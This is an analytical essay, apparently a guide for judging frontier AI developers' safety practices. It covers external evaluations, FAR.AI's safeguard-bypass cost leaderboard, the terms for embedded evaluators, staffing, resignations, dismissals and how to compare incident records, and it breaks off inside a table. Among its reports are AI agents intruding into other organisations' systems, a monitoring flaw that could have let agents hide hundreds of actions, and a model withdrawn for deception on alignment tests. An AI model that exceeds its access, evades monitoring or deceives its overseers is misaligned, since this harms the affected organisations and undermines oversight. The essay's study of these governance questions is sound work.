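METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several faults in this survey. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so estimates of 40% and 0.1% would have produced the same answer. Staff could see from the title and introduction that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached a threshold. Anthropic contacted the five people whose initial answers implied a higher risk to clarify what they had meant. METR thought this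 could push answers towards lower risk, although it saw no sign of strong pressure.

Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review. Alongside that review, it published a second version that assumed Anthropic would correct the statement.

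METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but said Anthropic's report did not establish this. METR relied on its own tests and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. If it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. For anyone judging the developer, the quality of the argument matters more than the conclusion about one model, because Anthropic will use the same kind of argument for more capable models.

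Anthropic's record here is mixed. Its main evidence was weak and it misreported a result, but it also gave a critic internal documents, let the critic publish, and had revised an earlier report after similar comments. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report in February and another in March, and expected the public text to change accordingly.

One of METR's criticisms was that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of AI research, when a large acceleration short of that could be dangerous too. This became more important in November, when METR published the results of a longer investigation inside Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing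 AI research probably caused most of the increase. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its own policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### Four developers under identical conditions

METR's two evaluations can't be used to compare companies, because METR did different work at each. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) described this as a general problem. It said that few organisations can do rigorous assessments and that there are no technical standards to make their methods consistent.

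FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, avoided it by running the same tests on one model from each of four developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat a model's safeguards reliably and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Safeguards counted as reliably defeated if a single method worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts.

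| Developer | Model | Estimated cost of defeating the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,000 (no reliable method found) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,000 (no reliable method found) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | $58 for every field tested, $24 for cyber alone |

FAR.AI said the spread was over a hundredfold. $14,000 is about 240 times $58, and the spread could be larger because $14,000 is a lower bound.

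The dollar figures assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools and makes little effort; they are not market prices. With expert attackers, the number of methods that worked on some models rose about tenfold. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and it warned that passing did not certify a model as secure. A poor result is more informative than a good one, because every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class that other developers already defended against. Google DeepMind and xAI could therefore have done better without new research. FAR.AI published no reply from either company with its announcement.

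Still, this is evidence about safeguards, not governance. The safeguards that FAR.AI tested stop users from getting dangerous help. They don't determine who can halt a release, how well the company protects its model weights, or what its own agents do inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest safeguards of the four, yet in the same summer both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

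A weak result doesn't show what caused it either. Managers at xAI may have overruled people who wanted better safeguards, nobody may have asked for them, or the company may have judged the model not capable enough to need them. These would be very different failures of governance, and an applicant for a safety job would want to know which one occurred. The result also goes out of date quickly, so FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as developers release new models.

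### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same that day.

Both companies had already allowed smaller outside tests. METR reported in March that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, did similar work at OpenAI. They could talk to some technical staff and read internal code and documents on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

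OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently say what it had removed. The company said the findings had helped it strengthen its working safeguards and that it had fixed every weakness affecting them, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. Even so, this is a clearer case of an evaluation leading a developer to change something than either entry in the checklist table.

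The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named after the September pledges was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported this alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding were not settled, and said it was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

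In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessment teams, and encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relayed a TechCrunch report, Anthropic waived its right to block what METR publishes. It can still ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR can publicly describe the removals and say whether it thinks they were justified. Only METR has these terms. Anthropic has two lower tiers for other evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need its permission to publish.

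The terms improve on the veto Anthropic held in the spring, but giving METR wide access doesn't guarantee that readers will see much of what it finds. Zvi noted that the published version of the November study of AI research at Anthropic left out the analysis of bottlenecks, and that some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk were redacted.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, which Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, described in detail:

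- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. METR had proposed a broader survey and had asked to analyse internal incidents.
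- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training. It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some lessons.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

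Zvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. The agreements are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages, and OpenAI limits who they can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed in October also saw the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase that fulfils its commitments under a September White House agreement, and said its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

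Zvi's most serious criticism is that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. They may learn a good deal about OpenAI's models and monitoring, but their findings won't help anyone judge whether the company keeps to its framework.

### What the White House accord and state laws add

The agreement OpenAI cited is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all three. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

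Under the White House AI accord, each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a developer with weak controls that work as designed could pass. The auditor reports to the board committee, so a company could also comply without publishing any findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord does not establish a common auditor appointed by government or a single method of testing. The signatories will meet to set standards themselves.

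State law goes further in one respect, because Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. These audits will be only as demanding as the promises each company makes in its framework. They should still be more useful to outsiders than the accord, since a company can't decline a legally required audit because it dislikes the auditor's last report. California has created a registry of auditors, which could help with the shortage of qualified organisations but doesn't by itself require any developer to hire an auditor.

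### Whether evaluators who need access can be independent

The dispute over independence is partly about money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR has other sources of income, and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Most evaluators are small nonprofits, however, and few could raise that much. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field has no viable business model yet (article reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

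Access matters more than money for an organisation like METR. METR lists 15 reports on model evaluations since 2023, and it did only three without the company's involvement, all on models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen team that anyone can download. For the leading American models, it worked with OpenAI or Anthropic each time. An evaluator writes each report knowing that a company that dislikes it could refuse to cooperate on the next one.

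Critics conclude that such reports shouldn't count as independent, however honest the evaluators are. Some compare the arrangement to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. They can also point to OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October. Two of them said they believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this, saying the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

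Evaluators reply that outsiders would otherwise know much less. Nobody outside OpenAI could have found the flaws in its internal monitoring by using its public products. METR also considers it reasonable for a developer to check a report for trade secrets, and says it changed no conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI's review. But it said that OpenAI had the legal right to block some conclusions, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

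Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on whether the report is favourable. If a company could have blocked an unfavourable report and didn't, readers have little reason to suspect that the evaluator was protecting it. That makes METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey credible. A favourable report under the same terms is weaker evidence, because the evaluator may have softened it and readers never learn how many unfavourable reports the company blocked. A veto can weaken favourable reports as evidence even if the company never uses it.

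Better terms would reduce the problem, but outside organisations would still depend on the developer. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to placing permanent inspectors in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive and hoped that other companies would follow. The comparison also fails because bank examiners have legal authority to be there, whereas METR's researchers are at Anthropic at the company's invitation, which more staff would not change.

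## What staffing, resignations and rules on speaking out show

A company's own safety staff see much more than outside evaluators, who see what the company agrees to show them. The resources and authority the safety staff have are a better guide to how seriously the company takes safety than the size of their team. People who quit can also reveal a good deal, but contracts and the fear of dismissal affect who speaks out.

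### Beyond headcount

The share of a company's staff who work on safety is more informative than the number. Thirty safety researchers would be a large group at a company of 300 but a small one at a company of 5,000. The share of computing power (compute) that safety researchers get also matters, because they need it to train and test models.

It also matters who safety leads report to. Johannes Heidecke became OpenAI's head of safety systems in 2024. WIRED reported that when he left, OpenAI put safety under Mia Glaese, who also leads research. The company said safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. The new arrangement may achieve that, but a manager in charge of both safety and research has to settle conflicts between them herself, and the people above her may never hear the arguments she rejected.

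Safety staff should be able to delay a release. Frameworks describe their formal powers, but actual delays are better evidence. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, Saachi Jain, by then the head of safety systems, reportedly said the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. So bad safety results can stop a launch at OpenAI, although it isn't clear who made the decision or whether the safety staff could have forced it.

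Turnover is harder to interpret because researchers of all kinds move between AI companies. Departures are more informative when safety staff leave at a higher rate than other staff, or when several senior people leave one team within months.

There seems to be no reliable public count of current safety staff at any of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute asked the companies about their safety teams in its survey, and its appendix is the best source for how the five that replied describe them. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* relays the latest number for OpenAI from the newsletter Platformer, but that number is for a team that no longer exists.

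Anthropic has published an estimate that safety took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This self-reported figure covers only one week and does not include the compute that serves customers. News reports differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives it as the safety share of research done by AI, while EconoTimes gives it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven work.

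| Developer | Latest public evidence | Who counted, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 6% of research compute in one week of July 2026; no staff total | Anthropic's own estimate |
| OpenAI | A seven-person team, closed in February 2026; no current total for staff or compute | Platformer, relayed by Tech Brew |
| xAI | No evidence of a meaningful safety team | Future of Life Institute, from evidence up to 3 June 2026, without a survey reply |
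| Alibaba Cloud | Safety work divided between the Qwen model team and Alibaba's security team; no numbers | Future of Life Institute, also without a survey reply |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral | No reliable figure for staff or compute | – |

Anthropic's draft prospectus for selling shares left out how much it spends on safety research, but acknowledged that this research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators would monitor figures like these, which would make them more credible.

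### Product work counted as safety work

Much safety work also improves the product. For example, training a chatbot to refuse abusive requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company can therefore raise its safety headcount by counting more of the people who do such work, without reducing any severe risk.

Imagine a company with 1,000 technical staff. Forty of them test models for dangerous capabilities or study how to keep AI under human control. Another 160 work on content filters, privacy compliance and keeping the service running. The company could say that 4% of its technical staff work on safety, or 20% if it also counts the second group.

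Anthropic's transfer of about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy raises the same problem. Engineers who protect model weights or contain AI agents are safety staff in the sense used here. But reliability work often means preventing outages for customers, and privacy work protects users from harms that are real but usually not catastrophic. The transfer could have added anywhere from a handful of safety staff to well over a hundred, depending on how many engineers went to each area and what they do there.

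Compute figures have the same weakness. Soni reports that Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, so its 6% safety share is cautious. A rival doing identical research could count that work as safety and report a higher share. A list of projects, with the people and compute given to each, would be much harder to inflate than a total.

### A promise of compute, and two teams that OpenAI closed

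In 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the company's compute over four years, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*. The team had about 20 people in late 2023, according to an interview with Leike.

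The team lasted less than a year. One member, William Saunders, resigned in February 2024. In April OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on the team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on it, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Sutskever and Leike announced their departures on the same day in May. Leike said he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "struggling for compute". Three days after the announcements, OpenAI confirmed it was closing the team. It said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, and some members moved to other teams.

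Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about safety who had recently left. It also reported that only three of the ten researchers and managers credited on a December 2023 announcement of superalignment grants were still at OpenAI. One of those three, Collin Burns, had left by August. Fortune (2024) listed him among further departures that included John Schulman, one of the company's founders.

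Fortune also reported that the superalignment team never got its 20%. The promise covered four years, so a shortfall in the first year didn't necessarily break it, and because the team closed, we can't know whether OpenAI would have caught up. A promise like this needs a yearly schedule and someone outside the team to check it. It should also be tied to the work rather than to a named team, or a reorganisation can end it. Comparing the 20% with Anthropic's 6% isn't useful, because the 20% was promised over several years and the 6% is an estimate of one week's use.

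In February 2026, OpenAI closed another team, called mission alignment. It had created the team in 2024 to keep the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses human ability, true to the company's mission of benefiting humanity. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, told Platformer that its research was "wrapping up" and that he would become "chief futurist". The team had only seven people, so closing it may not have reduced OpenAI's capacity much. To judge the closure, an outsider would need to know where the other six went and who took over comparing OpenAI's plans with its mission.

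xAI may have had no safety team to close. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team or was engaging with extreme risks. Some people at xAI may still work on safety, since somebody wrote its framework and the company didn't answer the survey. But FAR.AI needed only $58 to defeat the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5, and the Institute's finding makes it more likely that too few people were working on those safeguards.

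### Four resignations in 2026

People who resign in public usually mix what they saw at work with predictions and moral judgements. They are better informed than outsiders only about what they saw.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February. In a public letter he warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI. He wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most, and said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He was in a good position to know about weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards, but he didn't describe any. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he gave no specific reason for leaving. The letter may be entirely sincere, but it is weak evidence about the company because it contains no specific allegation that Anthropic could answer or readers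 could check.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI who resigned in the same week over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT, was much more specific. In the *New York Times* she argued that people had told the chatbot an extraordinary amount about themselves, and that advertising income would give OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules. OpenAI said it would label advertisements and that they would not influence answers. Both statements could be true, since OpenAI was describing its present rules and Hitzig was predicting that it would abandon them. Her argument depends mainly on how the business makes money, which outsiders can judge almost as well as she can. It concerns catastrophic risk only indirectly, because it is about whether OpenAI will keep its rules when they become expensive.

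Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. In his view, Anthropic's staff had, but they were racing anyway because they expected any rival to be less responsible. His account of these attitudes is valuable because few people can compare the two companies from the inside, although he can have known only some of his colleagues. His warning about extinction depends on general arguments about AI, which working at either company doesn't settle. He described his decision to leave as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" in a *New York Times* interview republished by The Irish Times,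 so it did not come from a single discovery.

Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic backed part of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. He thought companies continued because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In Nolan's account, both confirmed that people at Anthropic hold these beliefs, but neither said that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Within days Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Neither statement addressed the charge that the companies were already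 behaving recklessly. In November Zvi noted that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity, which makes a financial motive less likely.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October is the most informative of the four. He worked there for three and a half years, oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases, and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing systems and improving its safeguards when problems appear. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning.

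Robinson had watched OpenAI prepare a dozen launches, so his description of how it works deserves a lot of weight. His remedy is a policy opinion, which others can dispute without having worked there. OpenAI replied that it tries to keep its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra five days earlier supports this. But it doesn't refute Robinson, because OpenAI became much more cautious only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which is close to the pattern he describes.

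He also said he hadn't stayed to press for change because his team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had little time for anything larger, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. If he is right, OpenAI had too few safety staff for its pace of release, which no headcount would have revealed. He had hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his own. The firm may explain some of the attention he got, but it has no bearing on whether he was right. Readers should also check what job a critic held. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* wrongly called Robinson the head of OpenAI's safety department.

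### Who leaves and who stays

When critics of a company resign, the average opinion of it among the remaining staff improves. Suppose 100 people work on safety at a company and 30 of them think the company is reckless. 20 of those critics leave, and the company replaces them with people who accept its strategy. The share of critics has fallen from 30% to 10%, although the company has not become any safer. An applicant who asked the staff about the company's safety would get too favourable a picture.

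Something like this may have happened at OpenAI after its board tried to remove Altman in November 2023. About 95% of employees signed a letter demanding his return. Transformer noted that Aschenbrenner, Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe appeared not to have signed, though Leike had called on the board to resign. All four no longer worked there by May 2024.

Neither the employees who leave nor those who stay are a fair sample. Someone who quits in alarm may publicly explain why, while someone who leaves on good terms for a better offer rarely says publicly that the safety work was adequate. Employees who stay may hold equity, which gives them a financial reason to think well of the company.

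Statements are more useful when they go against the speaker's interests. Hubinger and Marks criticised the industry while working for Anthropic. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. A former employee who defended a company's safety record after joining a competitor would deserve similar attention.

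A critic who leaves also loses influence inside the company. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that loud objections from staff have been remarkably effective for the effort involved, partly because companies fear losing people they need. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff now aims to help employees hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, the former OpenAI employee who announced it, encouraged those who remain to think about how to use their leverage.

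### Agreements, complaints and dismissals

Departing employees who refused to sign OpenAI's old non-disparagement agreements, which were in use by 2019, risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly. He gave up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth so that he could criticise the company later, but he still had a duty of confidentiality. Ending non-disparagement agreements frees people to give their opinion of a company, but they often still can't reveal the internal facts behind it.

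The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The Institute therefore looks at how a company has treated people who spoke up, as well as whether its policy is public and well written. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no clear whistleblowing channel.

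A good policy lets employees report a danger even if nothing illegal has happened, protects their identity, and gives them someone to go to when the complaint is about the chief executive. The *Washington Post* reported that the investigation that cleared Altman to return to OpenAI's board in March 2024 gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew, which makes its outcome weaker evidence.

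OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in autumn 2026 is harder to judge. OpenAI investigated a leak after the news site The Information published details of GPT-6 Astra's design. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

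Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said he was told only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that he was given no reasons in writing. He believed he lost his job for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. He posted this alongside a letter to the company's oversight bodies, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced his statement. Wang was told she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. All three deny leaking, and Greenblatt denies having been the source.

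OpenAI's research leaders said they had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that they do not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. They also said they usually keep employment matters private. Financial Express printed their full statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The leaders agreed with the three researchers that monitoring is important, which makes it less obvious why arguing for it would have got anyone fired.

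Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though the meetings took place at the same time. The timing proves little, since a company that had found a shared breach would also want to act against everyone involved on the same day. The lack of written reasons is more troubling, because nobody outside OpenAI can test its account without them. Either way, the remaining staff now know that contact with an outside evaluator can contribute to a dismissal, but they don't know exactly what contact is allowed. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors, which would help even if OpenAI was right to fire him.

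### The letter that employers endorsed

Current employees can sometimes speak out together at less risk than alone. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which later reached 1,324 signatories, according to Mint Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). The letter warned of a real risk that capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

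The letter shows that some people who still work at AI developers, as well as some who quit, are concerned about the speed of development. It shows less about whether staff are free to criticise their employers. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that some of the most senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. The signatories asked for government support and did not accuse any company of breaking a promise. A letter demanding that one company cancel a particular training run would have been a harder test of that freedom.

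Ranking companies by their number of signatories would also be wrong. Larger companies have more people who could sign, and an employer's endorsement makes signing easier. Someone might refuse to sign because the letter asked for too little.

### How much silence is worth

Suppose ten safety researchers leave a company and all are free to speak. The chance that at least one complains in public might be 80% if the company is careless and 10% if it is careful. Silence would then be 4.5 times as likely if the company is careful as if it is careless (90% against 20%), so it would be quite reassuring.

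Now suppose that agreements and fear cut the chance of a complaint to a tenth of what it was, to 8% at the careless company and 1% at the careful one. Silence is then almost as likely at the careless company (92%) as at the careful one (99%), but a complaint is still eight times as likely at the careless company. These figures are invented, and they assume that restrictions deter justified and unjustified complaints equally, but they show why restrictions make silence nearly worthless as evidence while complaints can keep their value.

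The same reasoning applies to the Chinese developers that have no clear whistleblowing channel. The Future of Life Institute mentions no reported incidents there, but employees might have stayed silent about any problems because they had nowhere to report them.

Outsiders may also have reasons to stay silent. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* argues that AI safety organisations have criticised Anthropic relatively little because they fear losing funding or job opportunities. It also suggests a more innocent explanation, that many people assume Anthropic is the most responsible developer. The Center led a public statement against Anthropic in November 2026, so it is a party to the dispute. An applicant can test the first explanation by asking whether an organisation that praises Anthropic, or says nothing about it, takes money from the company or its founders.

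## Comparing incident records fairly

The gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's incident figures reflects the size of their searches as well as the behaviour of their agents. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had searched billions of training and evaluation runs for such cases, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported. Anthropic's first disclosure that summer involved three organisations, and it had reviewed about 141,000 runs by then, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The two figures therefore don't show that OpenAI's agents were over thirty times as dangerous.

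### What a raw count leaves out

The number of incidents a developer reports depends on how often its models had the chance to cause one, what share of incidents the developer noticed, and what share of those it disclosed, all of which vary between developers.

Suppose Developer A reports 8 incidents in a year and detects 80% of those that happen, while Developer B reports 3 and detects 20%. Both disclose everything they detect, so dividing each developer's reports by its detection rate gives an estimate of its true total. Dividing that estimate by the amount of use gives an incident rate.

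| Hypothetical developer | Reported | Share detected | Estimated total | Hours of work by its agents | Estimated incidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 80% | 10 | 5 million | 2 |
| B | 3 | 20% | 15 | 2.5 million | 6 |

B looks less than half as bad as A by raw count, but three times as bad by estimated rate. If B's agents had worked 15 million hours, its rate would be 1 per million, half of A's. If B disclosed only half of what it detected, its estimated total would double to 30.

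The estimates are also much less certain than they look in the table. Even if we knew the detection rates exactly, and each incident had the same independent chance of detection, B's 3 reports would be compatible with about 4 to 40 true incidents, and A's 8 reports with 8 to 14 (95% intervals). The ranges overlap, so these reports don't establish that B had more incidents than A, but B's low count is no reason to think it had fewer.

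In practice nobody knows the detection rates. B's estimate is lower than A's if B's detection rate is above 30%. A developer could measure its own rate by staging incidents and counting how many its monitors caught. Outsiders sometimes get limited evidence about the rate when someone other than the developer finds an incident first. For example, Transluce reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon (2026) described it in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

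The right measure of use depends on the incident. Harm to the public should be compared with public use, but most of the serious cases of 2026 happened in internal tests, where the number and type of tests matter more. A company that runs many hacking tests has more chances of an accident than one that runs none. It also learns more about what its models can do, so a fair comparison shouldn't rank it below a company that had fewer accidents only because it tested less.

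### A hospital study in which better units reported more errors

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found higher rates of detected drug errors in hospital units with better leadership and working relationships, though she had expected lower rates. Trained investigators working independently of her looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals for six months. They checked patients' charts and visited the units every day, and they collected confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher rates, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly).

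Edmondson's figures suggest that units with good managers had higher error rates because staff were more willing to report mistakes, not because more went wrong. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because somebody volunteered them. It was 0.31 for errors that investigators also found in the charts, too weak to be statistically significant with so few units. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking matched the error rates closely, with one exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

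The study covered only eight units, and the survey's direct measure of willingness to report had a weaker correlation with the error rate, 0.55, which was not significant. Edmondson also acknowledged that she couldn't separate how often people made errors from how often somebody detected them. She therefore showed that a low rate of detected errors was poor evidence of safety, but not that the open units were safer.

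The same caution applies to AI developers, perhaps more strongly. In the hospitals, investigators looked for errors in every unit with the same methods. Nobody does this across AI developers, so differences in detection are probably larger. Developers also have lawyers and communications staff who can influence what they publish after someone reports a problem internally. But a high count is not a good sign in itself, because a careless company with good monitoring will also have a long list of incidents, and being honest about them doesn't undo the harm.

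### Five questions about each incident

You can learn more about a developer by asking five questions about each incident than by counting its incidents. How severe was the incident, and how much worse could it easily have been? Could the company have prevented it with measures it already had or knew about? Who discovered it? How long did the company take to tell the people affected, and then the public? What did the company change afterwards?

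The table applies them to four cases. In three, AI agents entered other organisations' systems during internal work. The fourth is different in kind because users of a public product, xAI's chatbot Grok, caused the harm with its help.

| | OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal, June 2026 | Anthropic models and three organisations, from April 2026 | Grok's images of real people, around January 2026 |
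|---|---|---|---|---|
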